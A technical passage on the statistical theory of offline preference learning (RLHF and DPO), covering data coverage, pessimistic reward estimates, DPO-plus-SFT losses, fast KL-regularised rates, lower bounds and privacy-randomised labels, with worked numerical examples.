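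This helps when the comparison policy has only a few poorly covered responses. It doesn't help with the trained policy in the four-response example, which gives the bad response 119 times as often as π_ref does. That response makes up 60% of the trained policy's output, so Cov_100 is 0.60.

Chen and colleagues study pretraining rather than preference training, and measure how well a model covers the distribution of its training data. On a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. When the model had many attempts at each problem, the coverage profile predicted better than KL whether one of them would succeed. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while KL kept improving. Their theory suggests that length need not matter much because most tokens are nearly determined by the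 text before them, so only a few contribute much uncertainty. This is encouraging for π_ref as a source of data, but the evidence comes from a synthetic task.

They also point out that nobody can estimate the coverage profile in general, because the true data distribution's probabilities are unknown. The same problem arises in RLHF, where π*'s probabilities are unknown. But for a trained policy, both π̂ and π_ref are available, so developers can sample responses from π̂, compute the ratio π̂/π_ref for each, and count how many exceed N. The count shows how far the policy has moved into poorly covered responses, but not whether the rewards for those responses are wrong.

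### Data from another model

So far, π_ref has both generated the data and served as the reference policy in the KL penalty. When a different distribution μ generated the responses, the change of measure uses π/μ, but the penalty still measures divergence from π_ref. Keeping the policy close to π_ref then no longer ensures that it stays close to the data.

If π_ref gives a response probability 0.2 and μ gives it probability 0.0001, that response alone contributes 0.2²/0.0001 = 400 to the coverage coefficient of π_ref. The learned reward may therefore be unreliable even for the policy that training starts from, and a larger β would not help. Song and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch realistic because people often collect datasets in advance, but their main theorems assume that μ and π_ref are the same.

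When the model μ that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model π_ref on the chosen responses. This brings π_ref closer to the data but also changes the objective, because the optimal policy depends on π_ref. Since the fine-tuning uses only the chosen responses, π_ref may also differ from μ where people usually rejected μ's responses.

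## Can pessimism reduce the coverage that is needed?

The error bound for a KL-regularised method depends on how well the data cover both the comparison policy π_c and the trained policy π̂. Pessimism removes the dependence on π̂. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data, instead of by its estimated value.

### Why a low estimate is enough

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy, with or without the KL penalty. Let Ĵ(π) be an estimate that is never too high, so Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) for every π, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises Ĵ. Then

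J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c).

The first inequality holds because Ĵ does not overestimate the value of π̂, and the second because π̂ scores at least as high as π_c on Ĵ. The right-hand side is the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the value of the comparison policy, and it no longer involves the trained policy.

Any two-sided error bound gives such an estimate. If the estimated value of each policy π is within m(π) of the truth, subtracting m(π) makes the estimate safe, and the shortfall is at most 2m(π_c). The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain the margin m(π).

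Preference comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a pessimistic reward estimate is "never too high" only relative to some baseline response or policy. The baseline's reward cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. Pessimism also doesn't help with a good policy that the data hardly cover. The margin subtracted for uncertainty is large for that policy, so the guarantee comparing the learned policy with it is weak.

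### A confidence set for linear rewards

The margin has an explicit formula when rewards are linear. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of d known features with length at most L, and θ has length at most B. Let Σ be the average of the matrix (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))ᵀ over the n comparisons. Σ is large in the directions of feature space along which the compared responses often differ.

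Their method first fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the ellipsoid

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, where f = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

C is a constant, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward difference. The paper evaluates γ at LB, but two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so the safe value is 2LB, which the paper uses in its theorem for rankings split into pairs. If Σ has no inverse, the method adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, which widens the ellipsoid slightly.

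The second step finds the lowest value that a policy could have under any θ in the ellipsoid. Let u be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed baseline vector v. By Cauchy–Schwarz, u·θ is at least

Ĵ(π) = u·θ̂ − f·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The method returns the policy that maximises Ĵ. By the argument above, this policy's plain gap to π_c is at most 2f·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u is computed for π_c. The square root is a coverage coefficient for π_c alone.

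The choice of v matters because some feature directions never appear in a comparison. If the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), their difference is (0, 1), and the data contain no information about the first coordinate. With v = 0, the penalty for the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, but with v = (1, 0) the square root is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb.

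They also prove that greedily maximising the maximum-likelihood reward can fail. For one problem with four responses, the resulting policy has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most of order log(1/δ)/√n.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose the dataset compares A with B n − 1 times and A with C once, and A's reward is 1 higher than C's and also higher than B's. C wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood rates C above A and the greedy policy always gives C, so the expected loss is at least 0.27 however large n is. Now suppose the three responses have unrelated features and v = φ(A). The square root is about 1 for B and √n for C, which cancels the 1/√n in f, so the margin for C does not shrink. If the ellipsoid contains the true θ, the lower bound is 0 for A and at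 most −1 for C, and the pessimistic policy gives A.

The greedy policy in this theorem has no KL penalty, so the theorem alone does not show that KL-regularised training fails. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty used for InstructGPT can serve as a form of pessimism, but the four-response example shows that it can be a poor substitute.

Their rate is close to the best possible. For large enough n, no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of Λ√(d/n) across all problems where √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) is at most Λ for the optimal policy. This matches the upper bound if the reward range, and therefore γ, is treated as a constant.

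For a neural network, the calculation is feasible if φ is the frozen last hidden layer and training fits only θ. With 4,096 features, Σ has about 17 million entries and is easy to invert. In practice, developers train the whole reward model, so φ changes during training and the theorem no longer applies. Treating all 7 billion parameters of a typical model as features would require a matrix with about 5 × 10^19 entries. Finding the best policy is also awkward because the penalty depends on features averaged over all prompts, so the learner cannot choose responses one prompt at a time.

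### Pessimism with the KL penalty in the objective

Xiong and colleagues extend this method to the regularised objective J_β, again with linear rewards of bounded size. Their first version subtracts the KL penalty from the lower bound and maximises the result over policies. Their second subtracts an uncertainty bonus from the reward of each response:

r̂(x, y) = r_MLE(x, y) − w·Γ(x, y), with Γ(x, y) = √((φ(x, y) − v)ᵀ(nΣ + λI)⁻¹(φ(x, y) − v)).

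Here r_MLE is the maximum-likelihood reward, and w is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²). Ordinary KL-regularised optimisation of r̂ then returns π̂. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_β(π_c) − J_β(π̂) ≤ 2w·E[Γ(x, y)] − β·KL(π_c‖π̂), with y drawn from π_c.

The first term is twice the margin. The second appears because π̂ exactly maximises the KL-regularised objective for r̂, so its value on that objective exceeds that of π_c by exactly β·KL(π_c‖π̂). Keeping this second term is one way to get the faster rate for the regularised gap, whereas dropping it gives the slow rate.

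If the comparisons keep testing the same feature directions as the dataset grows, nΣ grows in proportion to n and Γ shrinks like 1/√n. Reaching a gap of ε then takes on the order of w²·K/ε² comparisons, where K is the average of (φ − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − v) under π_c. For d = 100, K = 10, δ = 5%, a largest reward difference of 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 11 million comparisons, before accounting for a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

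The first version has the smaller margin because it averages the features before measuring their length. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with features v + u and v − u. Any error in θ raises one response's estimated reward by as much as it lowers the other's, so the policy's value has no error. The first version correctly subtracts nothing, whereas the second penalises both responses.

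Unlike plain DPO, the first version can also guarantee that the trained policy π̂ is no worse than π_ref. If v is the average feature vector of π_ref, the margin for π_ref is zero whatever the data cover, so using π_ref as the comparison policy gives J_β(π̂) ≥ J_β(π_ref). The KL penalty of π_ref is also zero, so the expected true reward of π̂ exceeds that of π_ref by at least β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

But the second version is much easier to run. A developer can pass r̂ to PPO or use it in a loss like DPO's. The policy's implicit reward equals r̂ up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so adding w·Γ to it gives r_MLE up to that term. Substituting this expression for r_MLE into the Bradley–Terry likelihood adds w·(Γ(x, y_w) − Γ(x, y_l)) inside the logistic function of the DPO loss.

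Both routes still need Γ for every response, and nobody has a formula for Γ that is guaranteed to bound the error of a fully trained network. Developers can substitute a heuristic, such as the disagreement between several reward models, but the theorem then holds only if the heuristic bounds the error, including on responses unlike any in the data. Developers cannot confirm this from the preference data.

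### Letting the reward class supply the doubt

Two papers from May 2024 avoid explicit uncertainty estimates: Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Let L(r) be the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, and let π_base be a baseline policy that the data cover. In common notation, both papers choose π to maximise

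min over r of { α·(E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) },

with y drawn from π and y₀ from π_base. The minimum selects a reward under which π does badly, at the cost of a worse fit to the comparisons. The weight α sets the exchange rate between the two. Mei and colleagues point out that this amounts to a confidence set whose width depends on α and π.

This is pessimism in the sense defined above. Let r* be the true reward. After dividing by α and subtracting the constant L(r*)/α, the expression at r = r* equals the true regularised value of π relative to the baseline. If the class contains r*, the minimum cannot exceed this value. The estimate is therefore never too high, and it remains only to bound how far it can be too low for π_c.

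Liu and colleagues bound it as follows. For a reward r in the class, let e be the root-mean-square error of its reward differences on the data. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over the class, of the average error when comparing π_c with π_base to e. A reward can therefore underrate π_c by at most C·e. But a reward with error e also fits the data worse than r*, by at least c·e² minus a term of order log(N/δ)/n, where N is the covering number of the reward class and c shrinks exponentially with the reward range. The underestimate is then at most

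max over e of (C·e − c·e²/α) + order of log(N/δ)/(αn) = αC²/(4c) + order of log(N/δ)/(αn).

With α and β both proportional to 1/√n, every term is of order 1/√n, including the β·KL(π_c‖π_ref) that converts the result to a plain gap. The bound grows with C² because α is chosen without knowing C. If C were known, setting α proportional to 1/C would reduce the dependence from C² to C.

The theorem assumes that the reward class is bounded and contains the true reward, and that the data cover π_c and π_base. It does not assume convexity. But it applies to the max–min problem, and solving that problem would require an adversarial search over reward networks for each candidate policy during training.

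### The swap that produces a fine-tuning loss

To get a practical loss, both papers exchange the order of the maximum and the minimum. With the reward fixed, the best policy π_r has a regularised value equal to the average of β log Z(x), and the implicit-reward formula gives

β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) = −β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)).

The reward now enters only through π_r, so training can adjust the policy directly. Up to a constant, the loss is

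DPO loss + αβ·E[−log π(y₀|x)].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on responses from the baseline policy. If the baseline is π_ref, this term equals αβ·KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), has the arguments in the opposite order. The SFT term is large when π assigns low probability to responses that π_ref often produces.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is smallest when the second response has probability zero, but it does not settle how the other two share the probability. A policy that gives the worst response half the time is therefore a valid solution. Fine-tuning on the chosen response moves all the probability to the best one. (People would prefer the second response 38% of the time, and the same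 loss would then always give that one.)

For any function, the max–min value is at most the min–max value. The two are equal here if the reward class is compact and convex (a convex class contains every weighted average of two of its members). The minimised expression is convex in the reward, because the expected reward is linear in the reward and −log σ is convex. Liu and colleagues allow a slightly weaker condition, that some reward in the class does at least as well as the average for every policy. The KL penalty then ensures that the policy from the swapped problem also solves the original one.

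Linear rewards meet the condition, and so does the class of all rewards with a given Lipschitz constant. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a larger network. The average of two implicit rewards corresponds to the policy √(π₁π₂), rescaled to sum to one. To meet the condition, a language model would have to be able to represent this distribution over whole responses for every pair of policies in its class.

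### What goes wrong without convexity

Huang and colleagues prove that the DPO-plus-SFT loss has no general guarantee based on single-policy coverage if the class is not convex. Their counterexample is the two-prompt construction on which plain DPO also fails. On its four-response prompt, π_ref gives the good and bad responses equally often, so the average of log π under π_ref is the same for both candidate policies. The SFT term therefore cannot break a tie in the DPO loss, whatever α is.

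When neither rare response appears in the data, fine-tuning on the chosen responses still doesn't favour one policy over the other, because both give the same probabilities to the two responses that do appear. At β = 0.1, the method can still lose 0.299, the same as plain DPO.

The original max–min problem has a good solution on the same data. Under the worst-case reward, a policy scores only the smaller of its probabilities for the good and bad responses, which favours keeping the two equal. The best policy gives the safe response 97.4% of the time and loses only 0.003. Adding all weighted averages of the two rewards to the class makes it convex, and the DPO-plus-SFT loss then selects this same policy. The failure therefore comes from the swap rather than from the pessimistic objective.

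One fix is to solve the max–min problem directly by training a policy against an adversarial reward model, although exact solutions are infeasible for neural networks. Another is to train a linear reward on frozen features, which restores convexity but requires samples from the changing policy to estimate the gradient of log Z. Huang and colleagues instead switch to a chi-squared penalty.

Online learning does not have this problem, because an optimistic learner maximises over both rewards and policies, and two maximisations can be done in either order. Huang and colleagues note that Xie and others proved guarantees without a convexity condition for an online method that reverses the sign of the SFT term.

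Even where the swap is valid, some proofs require more than single-policy coverage. Mei and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/√n on the regularised gap for linear rewards. Its constant includes κ², where κ measures how poorly the data cover the difference in average features between the trained policy π̂ and the baseline. If these averages differ by 0.1 along a direction that no comparison tests, κ² is about 0.01n, and the corresponding term in the bound grows like 0.01√n. The theorem is therefore informative only if the data also cover π̂. Liu and colleagues prove a result for the same linear class that avoids this requirement.

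### The loss in practice

When the baseline responses are the chosen ones, adding the SFT term to DPO takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes those responses' log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues used this version to train two 7-billion-parameter chat models, and set the weight α to 0.005 after comparing results on held-out prompts.

| | Mistral-based: DPO | Mistral-based: DPO + SFT | Gemma-based: DPO | Gemma-based: DPO + SFT |
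|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score (1–10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new models beat the DPO models 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly above 50%. The chosen responses also kept a higher probability during training than they did under DPO. But the added term rewards that, so the higher probability is not separate evidence that the policy exploits fewer reward errors.

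The guarantee does not cover these models. Their policy classes are not known to satisfy the convexity condition, training does not find an exact minimum, and the theorem sets α and β according to n and the reward range. Mei and colleagues ran a test closer to the theory, with ten unrelated responses and a policy that can assign them any probabilities, which makes the swap valid. Their method's average gap over 50 runs was smaller than that of plain maximum likelihood at every dataset size they tried.

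## How many comparisons are needed when the penalty counts in the score?

Pessimistic methods need the data to cover only one policy, but their usual bounds shrink like 1/√n. A rate of 1/n is possible for the regularised gap.

Most of the theorems behind this faster rate assume that the data are numerical ratings instead of comparisons. π_ref generates one response to each prompt, and the learner observes that response's reward plus noise. In this section, n is the number of ratings until the discussion returns to comparisons.

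### Why small reward errors cost so little

Let Δ be the error in a learned reward, so the learned reward is r + Δ. The policy that is optimal for it is proportional to π*·e^(Δ/β), and its regularised gap is β times its KL divergence from π*. For small errors this gives

regularised gap ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β), with the variance taken under π*.

The gap has no term proportional to Δ because π* maximises J_β, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum. An error that is the same for every response leaves the policy unchanged, so it does not add to the gap. Reward errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so the gap, which scales with their squares, shrinks like 1/n.

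Suppose two responses are equally good, π_ref gives each probability 1/2, and β = 1. If the learner overrates one by 0.1, it gives that response 52.5% of the time, and the gap to the optimal score is 0.00125. An error of 0.01 makes the gap a hundred times smaller. Without a penalty, the learner would always give the response with the higher estimate. If the true rewards differed by δ and it chose the wrong response, it would lose δ. In the hardest cases δ is about as large as the estimation error, so the loss shrinks only like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

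The quadratic formula holds only while the errors are small compared with β. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the same example raises the overrated response's probability to 99.995%. The formula gives a gap of 0.125, but the true gap is 0.007, because the policy has almost no probability left to move. The gap never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest errors, and this linear bound is the useful one when the penalty is weak and there is little data.

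### An unknown policy in the error bound

An exact version of the quadratic formula also covers large errors. Let π_t be the optimal policy for the reward r + tΔ, so that π_0 is π* and π_1 is the trained policy. As t increases, the gap of π_t grows at the rate (t/β)·Var(Δ), with the variance taken under π_t. By the mean value theorem, some t between 0 and 1 satisfies

regularised gap = (t/β)·Var(Δ) ≤ (1/β)·E[Δ²], with responses drawn from π_t.

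This lemma comes from *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, the 2024 paper that first obtained the fast rate for this kind of offline problem. The lemma is hard to apply because π_t depends on the reward error and is therefore unknown, while the data control E[Δ²] only under π_ref.

*Sharp Analysis* deals with this through its coverage coefficient D², which limits the error at every response. The average squared error on the data is of order log N/n, where N is the covering number of the reward class, so a regularised gap of ε takes on the order of

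D²·log N/(βε)

ratings. This is all-policy coverage: one rare response can make D² huge, even if the response is so bad that π* practically never gives it.

### How pessimism replaces the unknown policy

Zhao and colleagues reduce the requirement to single-policy coverage with KL-regularised pessimistic contextual bandits (KL-PCB). The method estimates the reward by least squares, lowers the estimate where the data are sparse, and returns the optimal policy for the lowered reward.

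The amount subtracted comes from a version of D² for individual responses. For a prompt x and response y, D²(x, y) is the largest value of

(g(x, y) − h(x, y))² / E[(g − h)²]

over all pairs of rewards g and h in the class, with the expectation taken over the data. If the class contains the true reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average squared error of the fit under π_ref is at most b² = 128·log(2N/δ)/(3n), plus a small term from the covering. The fitted reward is therefore wrong by at most b·D(x, y) at each response. KL-PCB subtracts exactly this amount, so its final error Δ lies between −2b·D(x, y) and 0.

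Underrating a response is much safer than overrating it by the same amount. Suppose β = 0.1 and π* gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. If the learner overrates B by 0.5, it gives B 60% of the time and the regularised gap is 0.21. If it underrates B by 0.5, it almost never gives B and the gap is 0.001. The average squared error under π*, divided by β, is 0.025 in both cases, so it bounds the gap from underrating but not the gap from overrating.

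The proof of KL-PCB turns this asymmetry into a general inequality. As t increases, E[Δ²] under π_t changes at the rate

(1/β)·(E[Δ³] − E[Δ²]·E[Δ]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of Δ² and Δ. When Δ is never positive, Δ² falls as Δ rises towards zero, so the covariance cannot be positive. Setting Y = −Δ and applying Jensen's inequality twice gives E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]^(3/2) ≥ E[Y²]·E[Y], which is the same claim with the signs reversed.

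So E[Δ²] is largest at t = 0, where π_t is π*. As t grows, the policy moves away from the responses with the largest errors, since those are the ones the learner underrates most. The optimal policy can now replace the unknown one:

regularised gap ≤ (1/β)·E[Δ²] ≤ (4b²/β)·D²_π*, with responses drawn from π*.

For a small enough target ε, KL-PCB needs on the order of D²_π*·log N/(βε) ratings, where D²_π* is the average of D²(x, y) under π*.

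The usual pessimism argument starts from the same lowered reward but bounds the gap by how much the estimate underestimates the value of π*. The KL penalty cancels from that difference, which removes the curvature that makes the fast rate possible. The resulting bound is the average of −Δ under π*, which shrinks only like 1/√n.

In the four-response example, a wrong reward swaps the values of two rare responses. With 100 ratings and δ = 5%, b is 1.37 and D is 10 for each rare response, so KL-PCB subtracts 13.7 from the reward of each. At β = 0.1 it gives the safe response 99.3% of the time, whichever reward the fit selects. Its regularised gap is 0.09, compared with 0.60 for the policy that uses the wrong reward without the subtraction. KL-PCB still misses the good response, which may not appear in the data.

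### What the coverage measure counts

If rewards are linear in known features φ, D²(x, y) is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D²(x, y) is 1/(ρ(x)·π_ref(y|x)). D²_π* can be much smaller or much larger than the largest ratio π*/π_ref.

An example adapted from Zhao and colleagues shows the first case. Three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. π_ref gives the third response once in 1,000 samples and the other two equally often in the rest. At β = 0.072, π* gives the third response about half the time, so the largest ratio of π* to π_ref is about 500. But the third response's reward is the sum of the rewards of the other two responses, and the data cover those two well, so D²_π* is only about 3.

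D²_π* can also be much larger than the largest ratio of π* to π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives each of ten unrelated good responses probability 1/80 and an eleventh response probability 7/8, while π* gives each good response probability 1/20. The largest ratio is then 4, but D²_π* is about 41 because it adds up the ratios of all the responses. The learner has to estimate the ten good responses' rewards separately, each from one eightieth of the data.

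### A limit on every method

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Let C* be an upper limit on the ratio π*/π_ref. For every method, there is a problem within this limit on which reaching a small regularised gap ε takes at least on the order of

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)·C*·log N

ratings. The theorem requires β < 1/(4 log 2) ≈ 0.36 and C* between 2 and e^(1/(4β)). Some upper limit on C* is inevitable, since bounded rewards already cap the ratio at e^(1/β).

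The hard problem has S prompts with two responses each. π_ref gives one of them, the rare response, with probability 1/C*. The rare response's reward is either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ, independently for each prompt. The other response has a known reward, chosen so that π* gives the rare response slightly more or less than half the time, depending on the sign before δ. The rare response to a given prompt appears in the data about n/(SC*) times, so the learner cannot reliably determine the sign if δ is about √(SC*/n).

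Not knowing the sign lowers the score by on the order of δ²/β if δ is below about 2β, and on the order of δ otherwise. Substituting for δ gives SC*/(βn) in the first case and √(SC*/n) in the second. Since log N is of order S in this construction, solving for n gives the theorem. The two terms in the minimum are equal at ε = β, so the fast rate helps only when the target gap ε is smaller than the penalty weight β.

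This is a worst-case result, so it does not conflict with the linear example, where a good estimate of two common rewards also determines the rare one. The upper bound still contains D²_π* while the lower bound contains C*, a mismatch that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

In their simulations on two-response problems from this construction, the regularised gap of KL-PCB shrank roughly as 1/n. They also ran a test with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where each image is a prompt and the ten digits are the responses. A reference policy that chose "0" half the time and otherwise picked a random digit did worse than a uniform one on small samples, but the difference faded as the sample grew. This is a mild test of poor coverage, because that policy gives the other nine digits half the probability they have under the uniform one.

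### When the rate changes

For finite problems with unrelated responses, Ji and colleagues close the gap between the bounds up to logarithmic factors. Let S be the number of prompts and A the number of responses to each. Their version of KL-PCB estimates each reward by its average rating and subtracts √(4·log(2SA/δ)/k) if the response has k ratings. The regularised gap is then of order

- SAC*/(βn) once n exceeds about SAC*/β²,
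- √(SAC*/n) for smaller n.

Both bounds come from the same lowered reward. With one prompt, the square of the amount subtracted for response y is about 1/(n·π_ref(y)). Its average under π* is the sum over y of π*(y)/(n·π_ref(y)), which is at most AC*/n. The moment inequality divides this average by β to give the fast bound. The slow bound uses the average of the amount subtracted, not its square. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that average is at most of order √(AC*/n) for any β.

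For S = 1, A = 10, C* = 4 and β = 0.1, SAC* is 40, and the change occurs near n = 40/0.01 = 4,000. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| n | SAC*/(βn) | √(SAC*/n) | Bound that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.01 |

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 ratings only halves the bound, while going from 4,000 to 40,000 cuts it to a tenth. The faster decrease always begins where the bound equals β. Halving β to 0.05 would move that point to 16,000 ratings and double the bound beyond it.

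These figures are only orders of magnitude. At δ = 5%, the constant and logarithms in the proof of the fast bound multiply that bound by about 4,600, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would require about 184 million ratings. With its stated constants, the matching lower bound for the slow regime holds only for n ≤ 0.5 in this example, so it does not apply at n = 1,000.

The two lower bounds use different hard problems. With a strong penalty, π* spreads its probability over many responses, so errors on all of them add up. If π_ref is uniform and the reward of one response is uncertain by δ, guessing that reward wrong lowers the score by about δ²/(βA), and the learner can be unsure about a constant fraction of the A responses at once.

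With a weak penalty, the difficulty comes from ties between the best responses. Suppose π_ref is uniform over 30 responses, 10 equally good and 20 slightly worse. Without a penalty, always giving one good response is optimal, and its coverage ratio is 30. Even a tiny KL penalty spreads π* evenly over all ten good responses, reducing the ratio to 3. The learner still has to tell good responses from bad ones using about n/30 ratings each. This explains why the bound here contains √(AC*), while the standard bound without a penalty contains only √C*. Much of the factor A offsets the smaller C*, so its presence does not mean the penalty makes learning that much harder.

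### Doing without pessimism

D(x, y) is hard to compute for a neural network, as is the uncertainty bonus of Xiong and colleagues. A greedy method avoids computing it by using the optimal policy for the fitted reward directly, as ordinary two-stage RLHF does. According to Ji and colleagues, Wu and others (2025) proved that greedy sampling from preference data also has a fast rate, with a regularised gap of order e^(1/β)·log N/(βn).

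The lemma with the intermediate policy π_t shows where such a factor can come from. If the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1, so does every reward on the path between them. No intermediate policy then gives a response more than e^(1/β) times as often as π_ref does. The average squared error under π_t is therefore at most e^(1/β) times the average on the data, so the proof needs no separate coverage assumption.

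At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, while the coverage factor SAC* for the pessimistic method in the ten-response example is 40. But e^(1/β) is a worst case, because no policy can produce a response more than 1/π_ref times as often as π_ref does. If π_ref produces every response at least 1% of the time, 100 can replace e^(1/β) in the argument. For whole responses from a language model, however, 1/π_ref is usually far larger than e^(1/β).

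This result is compatible with the examples in which ordinary KL-regularised training fails. Those examples change with n, and the critical penalty weight is β = 1/(2 log n), at which e^(1/β) equals n². At that weight, the greedy bound grows with n, so it provides no useful guarantee. At a fixed β, the greedy policy eventually converges at the fast rate, but this can take an extremely large number of comparisons.

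### From ratings to comparisons

Ji and colleagues prove their theorems only for ratings, while the greedy bound is for comparisons. *Sharp Analysis* covers both kinds of feedback, as do Zhao and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues extend KL-PCB to comparisons by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood. Comparisons leave a shift b(x) in the fitted reward undetermined, but the proof can subtract this shift from the error and use the moment inequality as before. The number of comparisons needed is again of order D²_π*·log N/(βε), with a different D². Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope of the logistic function contributes only a constant factor.

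The definition of this new D² needs a correction. It divides (g − h − b(x))² by the variance of g − h under π_ref, averaged over prompts, and takes the smallest value over all shifts b. As written, the shift can differ between responses, so choosing b(x) = g(x, y) − h(x, y) makes D² zero everywhere, and the method would subtract nothing. The proof needs the same shift for all responses to a prompt. Setting b(x) to the average of g − h under π_ref meets this requirement and leaves the rest of the argument intact.

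The lower bound for comparisons is also of order C*·log N/(βε) when ε is small. For larger ε, the theorem gives (C*)²/ε², but its proof sets out to show C*/ε², which matches the result for ratings.

### Comparisons with private labels

Preference labels can reveal personal opinions, so a developer may want to randomise each one before anyone records it. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a pessimistic method based on KL-PCB. Each label keeps its true value with probability e^κ/(e^κ + 1) and flips otherwise, where κ is the privacy level (the paper's ε). A smaller κ gives more privacy. The learner knows the flip probability and includes it in the likelihood.

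Flipping shrinks the difference between the two choice probabilities by a factor of

q = (e^κ − 1)/(e^κ + 1).

The error in the learned reward grows by 1/q, and because the regularised gap is quadratic in that error, it grows by 1/q². The upper bound is of order

D²_π*·e^(R_max)·log N/(βq²n).

So n private comparisons give about the same guarantee as q²n ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound of order 1/(q√n) on the plain gap and note that the two bounds concern different objectives. Solving either bound for n shows that privacy multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/q².

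The paper's lower bound has (e^κ − 1)² in place of q² and C* in place of D²_π*. The two privacy factors differ only by a constant factor when κ is at most 1. For larger κ, (e^κ − 1)² grows without limit and the lower bound tends to zero, although even noiseless labels leave some error. The bounds therefore match in their dependence on privacy only when privacy is strong. The paper's definition of D² has the flaw described above and needs the same correction.

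Wu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 38,821 comparisons of assistant responses. The third column below shows that number of comparisons multiplied by q².

| κ | Labels flipped | Equivalent number of ordinary comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The initial supervised model had a win rate of 53.8%, and DPO with the true labels reached 70.4%. Less noise helped, as the theory predicts. But the paper reports no run of the same method with true labels, so the gap to DPO could come from the flipped labels or from the difference between the methods.

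### Why the plain gap stays slow

When the trained policy differs slightly from π*, its expected reward changes in proportion to the difference. The KL penalty changes by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so the two changes nearly cancel in J_β.

For example, suppose two responses have rewards 0 and 1, π_ref is uniform and β = 1. Then π* gives the better response 73.1% of the time. The table shows what happens if the learner underestimates the reward difference.

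| Error in the reward difference | Expected reward lost against π* | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.00001 |

Reducing the reward error tenfold reduces the regularised gap a hundredfold, but the lost reward only tenfold. So if the reward error shrinks like 1/√n, the lost reward does too, even when measured relative to π* itself.

Measuring the gap against the policy with the highest expected reward adds a second loss, because the penalty pulls π* towards π_ref. In the earlier problem with S = 1, A = 10 and C* = 4, if π_ref gives the best response 1/4 of the time, the largest ratio π*/π_ref is at most 4 at every β. The policy that always gives the best response has a KL divergence of log 4 ≈ 1.39 from π_ref, so the inequality that connects the two gaps adds 1.39β to the regularised gap.

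At β = 0.1, the second term is 0.139. Ignoring constants and logarithms as before, the bound on the plain gap is 0.149 with 40,000 ratings and still 0.139 with 4 million. A much smaller β makes the second term negligible, but it also puts the problem in the slow regime, where the regularised gap is of order √(SAC*/n). The bound is then about 0.032 with 40,000 ratings and 0.0032 with 4 million. Both are much lower than at β = 0.1, but the bound again falls only tenfold when the number of ratings grows a hundredfold.

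## Does the argument survive when another divergence replaces KL?

The theory so far uses two properties of the KL penalty. The penalty gives a simple formula for the implicit reward, and its curvature leads to the fast rate for the regularised gap. Other penalties can have either property without the other.

An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies through a convex function f with f(1) = 0 that is strictly convex around 1:

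D_f(π‖π_ref) = E[f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_ref.

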